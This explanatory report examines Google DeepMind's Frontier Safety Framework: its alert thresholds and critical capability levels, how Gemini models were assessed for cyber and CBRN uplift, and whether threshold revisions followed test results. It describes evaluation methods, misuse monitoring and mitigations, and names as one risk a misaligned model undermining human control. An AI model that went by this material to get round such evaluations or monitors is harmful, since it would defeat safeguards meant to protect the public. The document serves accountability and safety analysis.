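# Google DeepMind's safety framework revisions and the Gemini models that reached its alert thresholds

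## What is an alert threshold, and what is it for?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, publishes for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The laboratory tests its Gemini models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. For each kind of risk, the framework describes a level of ability at which a model could make severe harm more likely. An alert threshold is a little below that level. Once a model reaches the threshold, the laboratory has reason to expect that a later model could reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

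In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a new alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Google DeepMind published revisions of its safety framework in September 2025 and April 2026. Judging those revisions requires knowing what the thresholds measure and who applies them.

### The risks and the levels

The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers four areas. Three concern people misusing a model for CBRN threats, cyberattacks, or harmful manipulation, which means systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers two risks from AI development itself: models might accelerate or automate AI research faster than society can adapt, and a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might undermine human control.

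In each area the company defines one or more critical capability levels, at which a model could heighten the risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need. The levels are defined in words. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company calls this extra help uplift and measures it against what an attacker could do without generative AI. The definition includes no benchmark score, so somebody has to work out what a test result means for real-world harm.

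Since April 2026 the framework has also included tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe. The company has set them for CBRN and misalignment.

Alert thresholds exist because Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals while they keep improving. If the first warning came at the critical level, the company could have a dangerous model with no safeguards ready. When it introduced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, called the safety buffer, has to cover any progress between assessments. Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, described the same commitment in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, saying that the tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes critical and that the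 company should then put protective measures in place.

### One model's path to release

The CBRN assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, illustrates the whole sequence. Google DeepMind publishes a model's test results in a document called a model card. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) documents this assessment, which preceded the model's release on 1 August 2025.

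The work starts with threat modelling. Experts inside and outside the company set out how an attacker with few resources might cause mass casualties, and they look for the bottlenecks, the steps that are both difficult and indispensable. A model would reach the critical level that applied to Deep Think if it helped such an attacker significantly with "dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses), and so substantially increased the attacker's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

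Early-warning evaluations test how close a model is to a critical level. Under the current rules, the company runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown materially. Deep Think belonged to a family the company had already tested, but it differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro that the company ran the full set again. The simplest tests were multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. An attacker needs this knowledge but also much more, so a poor score is reassuring, while a good score is only weak evidence of danger. Specialists also graded the model's answers to open-ended questions. Eight internal and seven external experts then worked through specific attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would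 save.

All of this testing took place without the safeguards the released model would carry. The aim at this stage is to learn what the model can do, which Google DeepMind calls its inherent risk. The company also tries to give a model extra computing time and supporting software during tests, because a determined attacker would do the same.

The experts concluded that Deep Think gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Their judgement and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for declaring that it had reached the CBRN alert threshold.

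Reaching an alert threshold calls for a closer look at whether the model has also reached the critical level. When Deep Think launched, nobody yet knew whether it had. Outside testers' interim results were mixed. The model sometimes gave specific, usable technical help, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google DeepMind wrote that further study was needed and took what it called a precautionary approach.

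After an alert, the company decides on a response plan, which usually consists of mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who had them could remove every safeguard. Deep Think's weights were already protected in line with level 2 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, as the framework then required for the CBRN critical level. Deployment mitigations limit what users can do with the released model. The company blocked dangerous answers, scanned usage automatically, passed suspicious exchanges to human reviewers (including CBRN specialists) and reserved the power to disable abusive accounts. It also had teams attack these defences. It reasoned in part that building a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives the monitors many chances to notice.

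Staff wrote a safety case, an argument open to scrutiny that the mitigations had dealt with the risks they had identified. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it as the last step before launch. The company then released Deep Think to users without having settled whether the model had reached the critical level.

### What a finding means for release

A report that a Gemini model "hit a danger threshold" could refer to any of three findings, and they have very different consequences.

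An alert threshold is meant to signal that a model may soon reach a critical capability level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version of a hacking benchmark but none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had met the cyber alert threshold but had not reached the critical level, and released it. Under the current framework, a model below every capability level counts as an acceptable risk, so an alert alone does not stop a launch. An alert does require the company to assess the model more closely and form a response plan, which in some circumstances may consist of moving the threshold.

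An alert can also affect how later models are tested. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster model, in May 2026, it judged that the model's dangerous abilities were not materially greater than Gemini 3.1 Pro's and relied on the earlier model's assessment, except for cyber. Earlier models in the series had reached the cyber alert threshold, so the company ran additional tests and found the new model still below the critical level, according to its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026).

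*The company cannot rule out that the model reached the critical level.* Threat models and tests both have limits, so the company allows a safety margin. If the evidence does not exclude the critical level, Google DeepMind labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (its abbreviation for critical capability level) and mitigates "accordingly". Deep Think had this status for CBRN when it launched. The company treated it much as it would treat a model at the level, with the matching weight security, a safety case and a council review, and later concluded that it had not reached the level. This caution rested partly on company practice. The release rules in the April 2026 framework cover models that have reached a level and models that have not, with no separate rule for uncertain cases.

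When Google DeepMind says a model has reached the critical level, it is asserting that the model has the dangerous capability. The framework does not automatically ban such a model. The company may release it if a safety case supports the conclusion that mitigations have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and if the weights have the recommended protection or other protection the company considers adequate. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform government authorities. For misuse risks, the deployment test applies only to releases outside Google, so the company can continue to develop the model and use it internally without passing that test.

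Under the framework, the company can take into account that a small private release may carry less risk than a public one. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and limited who could use it. The restriction alone does not show which finding the company had made.

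### Who decides

People inside Google DeepMind make all of these decisions. In Deep Think's cyber assessment, security specialists read the benchmark scores alongside records of individual attempts before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level. For CBRN risks, the company describes a "holistic, expert-led decision". It also takes into account the results of outside groups' own tests.

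Approval for release is a separate decision. For Deep Think, the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, was responsible for it. The April 2026 framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but leaves unclear whether the council still makes the final decision or who sits on the body that does.

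Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it considers whether mitigations are proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Some subjectivity is unavoidable because nobody can run a real biological attack with and without a chatbot to measure the difference. The company also concedes that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because it lacks historical data. But the people making these judgements work for a company that wants to release the model.

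### Why the threshold should come before the result

That conflict of interest is the main reason to fix a threshold early. Suppose a company announces that any model solving more than half of a set of hard hacking challenges has reached the alert threshold. If its next model solves 60 percent, that model has clearly reached it. But if the company could choose the threshold after seeing the score, it could set it at 70 percent and give respectable reasons for doing so, perhaps sincerely.

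Moving a threshold so that a model passes makes the result less informative to outsiders. Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe models are more likely to pass than dangerous ones. Suppose 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones would pass under a fixed threshold. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.5 (90 divided by 20). If the company moves the threshold whenever a model would fail, every model passes, so the ratio is one and a pass doesn't change the odds. Medical researchers register which outcome a trial will measure before they collect the data for much the same reason.

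Fixing the rule early also lets staff argue about what counts as dangerous before a launch date is at stake, and the buffer gives them time to build safeguards. Outsiders, though, benefit only if they can see the results. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety later.

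There are good reasons to revise a threshold. One set early may be in the wrong place, because the science behind these thresholds is young. Phuong said the company's own tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified, and called for better ones. Tests can also become less useful. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, the company had retired several older cyber evaluations because they added little to its main benchmark. Keeping a poor threshold could hold back a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Google DeepMind has always reserved the right to revise the framework, and a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But a rule rewritten after a model has come close to it needs more support than one that was already in place, ideally reasons that would have been just as good had the model scored differently.

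Google DeepMind publishes the wording of its critical levels, so anyone can compare one version with the next. But the framework gives no scores for the alert thresholds, which may draw on expert opinion as well as test results. The company could therefore change where an alert begins without changing the published rules.

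## In what order did the revisions and the Gemini findings come?

Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of the framework before it reported any Gemini 2.5 alert, and very probably before it tested the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.0 came after both 2025 alerts were public. Version 3.1 came eight weeks after the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also reached the cyber alert threshold.

The sequence below runs up to April 2026. The framework dates come from Google DeepMind's website. Most of the model dates come from its *Model cards* list, which shows when the company last published or updated each card.

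| Date | Event | Version applied to the model | Alert findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Framework 1.0 | | |
| 4 February 2025 | Framework 2.0 | | |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro released | 2.0 | Nothing published |
| 16 April 2025 | First Gemini 2.5 Pro card | 2.0 | Card has no framework results |
| 9 May 2025 | Updated Gemini 2.5 Pro card | 2.0 | Cyber alert public by this date |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think released, with card | 2.0 | First CBRN alert; cyber alert continues |
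| 22 September 2025 | Framework 3.0 | | |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro card | 3.0 | Cyber alert; no CBRN alert |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash card | 3.0, going by the date | Relies on Gemini 3 Pro's results |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro card | 3.0, going by the date | Cyber alert |
| 17 April 2026 | Framework 3.1 | | |

Google DeepMind reasoned in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that the model did not need its own full assessment because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. The cyber alert in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also appears in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, part of a service that tracks changes in technology companies' documents.

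### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, based on the date in its version label (03-25). This was 49 days after version 2.0 of the framework came out. Google did not publish a model card with the release.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out on 9 April that the lack of a report went against Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, the company had agreed to publish a report for every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Those reports were supposed to cover tests for dangerous capabilities. Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", an answer the company had first given a week earlier. Kevin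 Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued that companies were releasing models too quickly if they could not keep even their voluntary commitments.

The first card, Google DeepMind's seven-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The company listed framework evaluations among its pre-release tests but gave no results, and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A Fortune headline quoted Bankston, an AI governance expert, calling the card meager and worrisome. He also noticed that Google planned a fuller report only once per model family, and worried that it would stop publishing separate results for specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

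A later edition of the same card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reports in its framework section that the March version of the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber. The company also repeated some of the cyber tests on a revised version dated 6 May, which answers a small part of Bankston's worry.

The company may have disclosed the alert slightly before 9 May. The card's framework section first covers the March version and then adds a paragraph presented as an update for the May version, which suggests there may have been an edition in between. Either way, the finding became public after 16 April and no later than 9 May. The card's 27 June update and the technical report on the whole 2.5 series came too late to be the first source. On 9 May the company was still promising to publish that report once the models were generally available.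 Anyone who takes the 27 June date in the company's list as the date of the finding will place it at least seven weeks too late.

The alert alone would not have blocked the release, but people could use the model for more than three weeks, and perhaps more than six, with no public notice that it had reached the threshold.

### What a publication date can establish

None of these dates is a test date, and Google DeepMind needs time between testing a model and publishing a finding. The company gives a month for ordinary benchmark scores (March 2025 in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card and July 2025 in the Deep Think card), but the summaries of dangerous-capability results in its cards have no such date.

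For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best clue to the timing is the April card, in which the company placed its framework evaluations before release. If that is right, it had at least raw scores by 25 March, up to 45 days before it published them. Two details weaken this clue. The spokesperson's statement to Nolan and Kahn mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not framework ones. In the May edition, the company also dropped the words "prior to release" and described framework testing separately, though that may just be editing. Even if the company had scores by 25 March, it may not have reached a conclusion by then. On 9 May, Google DeepMind wrote that it was still putting its response plan in place. It had deployed mitigations by 1 August, according to the Deep Think card.

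If a company publishes a finding before it issues a revision, it knew about the finding when it issued the revision. If the revision comes first, the publication dates don't show whether the company already knew.

Readers also can't tell from either order what the company knew when it began to write. If staff worked on version 3.0 from March to September 2025, they would have written the early drafts before the cyber alert was public and the last ones after both alerts. If they had instead started in August, with both findings already available, the public dates would be the same.

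### Before, alongside or after

Version 2.0 came before the findings. Google DeepMind published it on 4 February, 94 days before the 9 May card. That gap alone does not prove that the company was unaware of the cyber result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data runs to January 2025, so the company could not have finished training the model before then, and it had at most about five weeks to test the finished model before publishing version 2.0. It could have tested unfinished versions. However, Google DeepMind wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, and it later named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first model to reach the cyber alert. That alert is therefore very unlikely to have shaped version 2.0.

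Version 3.0 came 136 days after the 9 May card and 52 days after the Deep Think card, so the company knew of both alerts when it published the new rules.

The documents are less clear about what else, beyond the alert, Google DeepMind knew about Deep Think when it issued the revised CBRN critical level on 22 September. At launch, the company had left open whether the model had reached the old level. Its November report on Gemini 3 Pro does not date the later analysis that ruled this out. The company may therefore have revised the level knowing that Deep Think had not reached the old one, or while the question was still open.

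Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 22 September, before Gemini 3 Pro's release and 57 days before its model card. The company ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar earlier version of the model and made only limited checks on the final one. It did not date either round, so some of the testing could have started before 22 September, while the company was still finishing the framework. The company does state that it carried out the risk assessment in line with version 3.0.

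Version 3.1 came after every alert in the first table and 57 days after the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The card for the next release, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is dated 19 May 2026, 32 days after version 3.1, so work on that model almost certainly overlapped with the end of the revision. It is unknown whether the extra cyber tests on the model did too. Version 3.1 was the only update without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

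### Models and rules since April 2026

A new framework version did not mean that the company assessed every later model afresh. The main Gemini releases since version 3.1 are these:

| Date | Model | Status under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results; extra tests put it below the cyber critical level |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Card refers back to Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment |
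| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Card mentions recently strengthened mitigations |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Cyber and CBRN alerts; no tracked or critical level reached |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted at first; October report assesses tracked and critical levels |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced on this date; generally available from 10 November |

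The old and new rules overlap in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, which links to version 3.1 of the framework but relies on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, published two months before that version. Its conclusion covers only critical capability levels and does not mention the tracked levels that version 3.1 had introduced a month earlier. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card, published in July, refers to the same Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluation. In the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, published the same day, Google DeepMind wrote that it was still working to make the model harder to trick into giving prohibited answers.

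By August the company was applying both tiers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card lists the April 2026 framework as the latest and reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cyber and CBRN. Deep Think had also reached the CBRN threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro, which came between them, had not. The company promised the full framework report on Gemini 3.7 "shortly", so the summary again came before the detailed evidence.

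Google rolled out Gemini 4 in stages. It first offered Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills reported on 30 September in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). Google's announcement that day, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the model as "rolling out soon". Google DeepMind's list dates the Argon card to 13 October, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) followed in the same month. The card was either about two weeks late or on time, depending on which step counts as the release.

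A month after Argon, Google announced Carbon in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), calling it the company's strongest model and highlighting its cybersecurity abilities. Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got access on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Google's list of cards includes none for Carbon, but its newest entry is from 5 November, before the model was generally available, so this is not evidence that another card is missing.

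The list also has entries since version 3.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini Omni Flash (27 August) and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (5 November). The remaining Gemini entries are for specialised models: two for audio (26 August and 24 September), two for images (30 June and 6 October) and three in the Gemini Robotics line (one from 20 April and two from 30 July). The dates show when each entry was published or last updated, so some of the models may have come out earlier.

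Google DeepMind's list of framework versions ends with 3.1. Rijo (2026) noted in a trade press article, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, that this was still the newest version on 23 September 2026. The October report on Argon has separate chapters on critical and tracked levels, a structure that began with version 3.1, so the company was evidently still using that version or an unnoticed successor with the same two tiers. The gaps between the four known versions were 263, 230 and 207 days. Gemini 4 Carbon became generally available 207 days after version 3.1, so if the pattern holds, another revision would be about due.

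## What happened to the cyber rules after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold?

About four and a half months after disclosing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was approaching its cyber critical level, Google DeepMind redefined that level and dropped a second one. By November 2025 it had also retired some older hacking tests and introduced a harder set. Gemini 3 Pro failed every challenge in the new set, which became the company's main evidence that the model was still below the critical level.

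Along with the alert, Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that revisions "in the next few months" might produce a model at the critical level. Outsiders can't easily check that forecast because the company changed the level and the main test for it within about six months.

### How the key skills benchmark works

Most of the cyber findings are based on hacking exercises that the company calls its "key skills" benchmark. To build it, staff chose a representative set of real attacks using threat intelligence and expert advice, then worked out which skills an attacker would need. The four skills are reconnaissance (finding and researching useful information), tool development (writing specialised software), tool usage (using existing software for routine tasks) and operational security (staying hidden during and after an operation).

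An outside vendor supplied about 50 challenges. In each one, the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, so it is usually clear whether it has succeeded. Easy challenges require the skills of a college student, medium ones those of a graduate student, and hard ones those of an experienced security professional. The 12 hard challenges matter most for the framework.

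The company gives a model many attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 10 attempts, 39 percent for 50 and 63 percent for 100. A solved challenge may therefore be one that the model rarely completes. This is a reasonable standard for an early warning, since a real attacker can often try again, but it also means that a model's score can rise just because the testers allow more attempts.

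| Published | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | New set, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 models, restated | | | 6 of 12 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | | | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 |

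### Why the Gemini 2.5 score rose from four to six

Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, according to its model card. Three months later, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, up from 6 for "Gemini 2.5 models". It did not explain why the earlier figure was now 6 rather than 4, but its notes on method rule out some explanations.

If the six refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro, extra attempts are the most likely reason for the higher score. The company listed 50 attempts per challenge for that model in August and 100 in November. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model in the same family, had 200. Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard challenge in both documents, so extra attempts can't explain a higher score for Deep Think.

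The challenges also changed, and the only change on record made some of them harder. Google DeepMind noted in the Deep Think card that it had made a few challenges more realistic since its technical report on the 2.5 series, which lowered older models' scores. Deep Think's score of four may therefore reflect more skill than Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of four in May. The company has also given the total as 50 challenges in some places and 48 in others, so it may have left some out or replaced them.

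Only Gemini 3 Pro received better tools, so they can't explain the restated 6, but they do complicate the comparison between 6 and 11. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web, had extra software for reading long files and running code, and could take more steps per attempt than the 40 allowed to earlier models. Google DeepMind acknowledged that these differences prevent a strict comparison. It also listed larger attempt budgets among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages, but this is true only against some older models. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts, compared with 50 for Deep Think and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

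Some of the jump may therefore come from better equipment. The company chose to measure its newest model accurately rather than keep test conditions constant, which is the right priority for finding out whether the model is dangerous. But changing the conditions makes it harder to estimate the pace of improvement, and the company needs that estimate to decide how large its safety buffer should be.

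The score of 11 also includes two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved through unintended shortcuts. Experts examined the records and concluded that the model could probably have solved them as intended, so the company counted them as a precaution. Without them the score would be nine, still above six.

### Two definitions under one name

The critical capability level (CCL) closest to the alert is called Cyber Uplift Level 1. Version 3.0 of the framework kept that name, but "CCL not reached" refers to a different level in the August 2025 card than in the November 2025 report.

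| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | High-impact cyberattacks | High-impact cyberattacks |
| Help from the model | Significant assistance | "Sufficient uplift" |
| Required effect | Costs or resources fall by "an order of magnitude or more" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Numerical bar | Tenfold | None |

The old definition was based on an attacker's costs. If an attack would have cost $1 million, a model that helped cut that to $100,000 reached the level, even if nobody then launched more attacks. The new definition is based on harm to victims, which depends not only on cost but also on how many people would use the cheaper method, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

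A model could meet either definition without meeting the other, so the rewording alone doesn't make the rule looser or stricter. A model that made a rare kind of attack ten times cheaper would have met the old definition, but might not meet the new one if few groups wanted to carry out the attack and defenders stopped most attempts. A model that only halved the cost of a common and destructive attack could meet the new definition if it led to many more successful attacks, though it would have fallen short of the old one.

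The baseline for comparison has become stricter. In May 2025, the company measured a model's help against what an attacker could do with 2024 AI technology. The current rules measure it against what an attacker could do without any generative AI. Suppose 2024 AI had already reduced the cost of a $1 million attack to $500,000, and a new model reduced it to $100,000. The reduction would be fivefold against the old baseline and tenfold against the new one. The assessment of a model now counts everything generative AI adds, including help that attackers already had.

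When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it added that the new approach assesses real-world harm more directly, while the old one looked mainly at capability in isolation. This is a reasonable justification, because the framework is supposed to prevent harm and cost is only a proxy for it.

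The change also removed the only number in the definition, a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. Outsiders now have much less basis for disputing the company's conclusions, because the threshold is harm at "severe scale" and the company makes the estimate itself.

The company still considers costs in its analysis. For Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of each phase AI might automate. It used this work to interpret the test results.

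The same method could have shown whether Gemini 3 Pro was below the old level. To reduce an attacker's costs tenfold, a model must eliminate 90 percent of them. If it can't help at all with a phase that accounts for 15 percent of the total, it can reduce costs by a factor of at most about 6.7 (1 divided by 0.15). A model with one serious weakness could therefore easily have stayed below the old level. But the company published no estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce an attacker's costs, so readers can't tell whether the new definition changed the result.

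### The level and the tests that disappeared

Version 2.0 had a second cyber level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1. A model would reach it by drastically reducing the cost of complete attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture", for example by automating the attacks. The uplift level was for more serious attacks, such as those on well-defended organisations or critical national infrastructure. Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level in version 3.0, and its later assessments cover only uplift.

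Under the new definition, cheap automated attacks on poorly protected targets can still count if their combined expected harm is severe enough, but no longer merely because they have become much cheaper. A model that allowed criminals to attack thousands of small firms might or might not be covered, depending on how the company adds up the damage, so the rules became looser in this respect, or at least less certain.

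The company assessed the autonomy level with an older group of tests, the autonomous cyber offence suite, which also required the model to find hidden information on simulated systems. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Deep Think solved 73 easy, 13 medium and 3 hard challenges. By November, Google DeepMind had retired its cyber tests other than the key skills benchmark, judging that they added little to it.

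That explanation fits the easy and medium challenges, since Deep Think had solved all or nearly all of them, but 10 of the 13 hard ones were still unsolved. The hard challenges may have been redundant if their results always rose and fell with those of the key skills benchmark, but the company published no comparison. They had also lost much of their purpose once the autonomy level was gone, since the company had never thought they could rule out dangerous uplift. A person might get help with parts of an attack that the suite did not test.

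### The harder test that decided the result

The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had not reached the uplift level because they struggled with most of the hard challenges. It considered these challenges "representative of real-world scenarios". If a model succeeded on them, the company would lose its main evidence that the model was below that level. Success would not prove that the model had reached it, though, because a real attack requires more than a series of separate tasks.

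Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, which removed most of that evidence. Google DeepMind accepted that this put the model above the alert threshold, then tested it on 13 new challenges. Each one simulated a complete attack with several stages, whereas the old challenges had tested individual bottlenecks. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them, and the company concluded from these "preliminary results" that the model was below the critical level.

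The old set clearly needed replacing because, with only one hard challenge left unsolved, it could barely distinguish a somewhat better model from a far more dangerous one. The company says it commissioned the new set, from the same outside vendor, because it expected the old one to become inadequate. The new challenges also cover all seven main attack patterns in the research behind the benchmark, more than the old set did. The company did not use the new results to cancel the alert, and it published both the score of 11 out of 12 on the old set and the zero on the new one.

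Outside testing also gave the conclusion some support. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google DeepMind's security team judged these findings consistent with its own results.

Other organisations face the same difficulty. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, says that clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set because the security landscape keeps changing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A rule that forbade new tests would soon leave every company with tests that its models always pass.

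The timing is still a problem because Google DeepMind first published a result from the new set in the same report that used it to clear Gemini 3 Pro. It had not announced in advance what score would indicate the critical level, and it gave no scores for earlier models. Readers therefore don't know how many of the 13 challenges a model would have had to solve to change the conclusion. Developers can always produce a test that their current model fails, so a failure is informative only if a model at the critical level would have passed. The company offered little evidence about whether such a model would have.

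A score of zero also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. A model that completes every stage but one scores the same as a model that fails at the start, and the company did not publish partial progress. The sample of 13 challenges is also small. If they were a random selection of similar attacks, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a model that could solve about a fifth of such challenges.

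The most serious weakness is that the test doesn't quite match the uplift level, which concerns how much a model helps a person who can take over when it gets stuck. Completing a whole attack alone is closer to what the discarded autonomy level described. In May, the company itself pointed out that tests of autonomous hacking can't rule out dangerous help to humans. That objection is weaker here because the new set covers more of an attack than the old suite, but it still applies.

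Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 challenges, which is evidence that it could not run a sophisticated attack unaided, but weaker evidence that it could not help a skilled team cause severe harm. The company relied on its own experts' judgement to assess that second risk.

### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

In its next full assessment, in February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. This assessment was less informative than the last because it gave no score on either set of challenges. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model solved any of the 13 that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to solve.

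The company did report one comparison, between Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computing time to reason. When the cost of that computing was included, the model performed considerably worse in Deep Think mode, and even with large amounts of computing, its results did not suggest greater ability. Cost matters for uplift because an attacker who pays more for the model saves less by using it.

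The card referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for further details, although it had just described that model as less capable. In the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had run the framework tests and published only a quick summary. In November, the company had hoped to give more details of the new challenges later. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed only one full safety report, the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

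Google DeepMind also placed the next models, up to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, below the critical level. By then, cyber alerts had continued for at least 15 months without the company judging that any model had reached that level. The original alert may have come early, as alerts are meant to. The new definition may also have made the critical level harder to reach. Without scores on a stable test, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

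Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google then released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected security professionals through its Fairwind Program. Google credited the model with finding a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Starting with vetted users makes sense because a tool that finds such flaws can help attackers exploit them as well as help defenders repair them.

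Google DeepMind assessed Argon against the cyber critical level in its October 2026 safety report. The cyber chapter is about seven pages long and includes sections on threat models and independent testing, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card summarised the domain in a few sentences. Argon's restricted launch does not by itself show whether the model reached the critical level.

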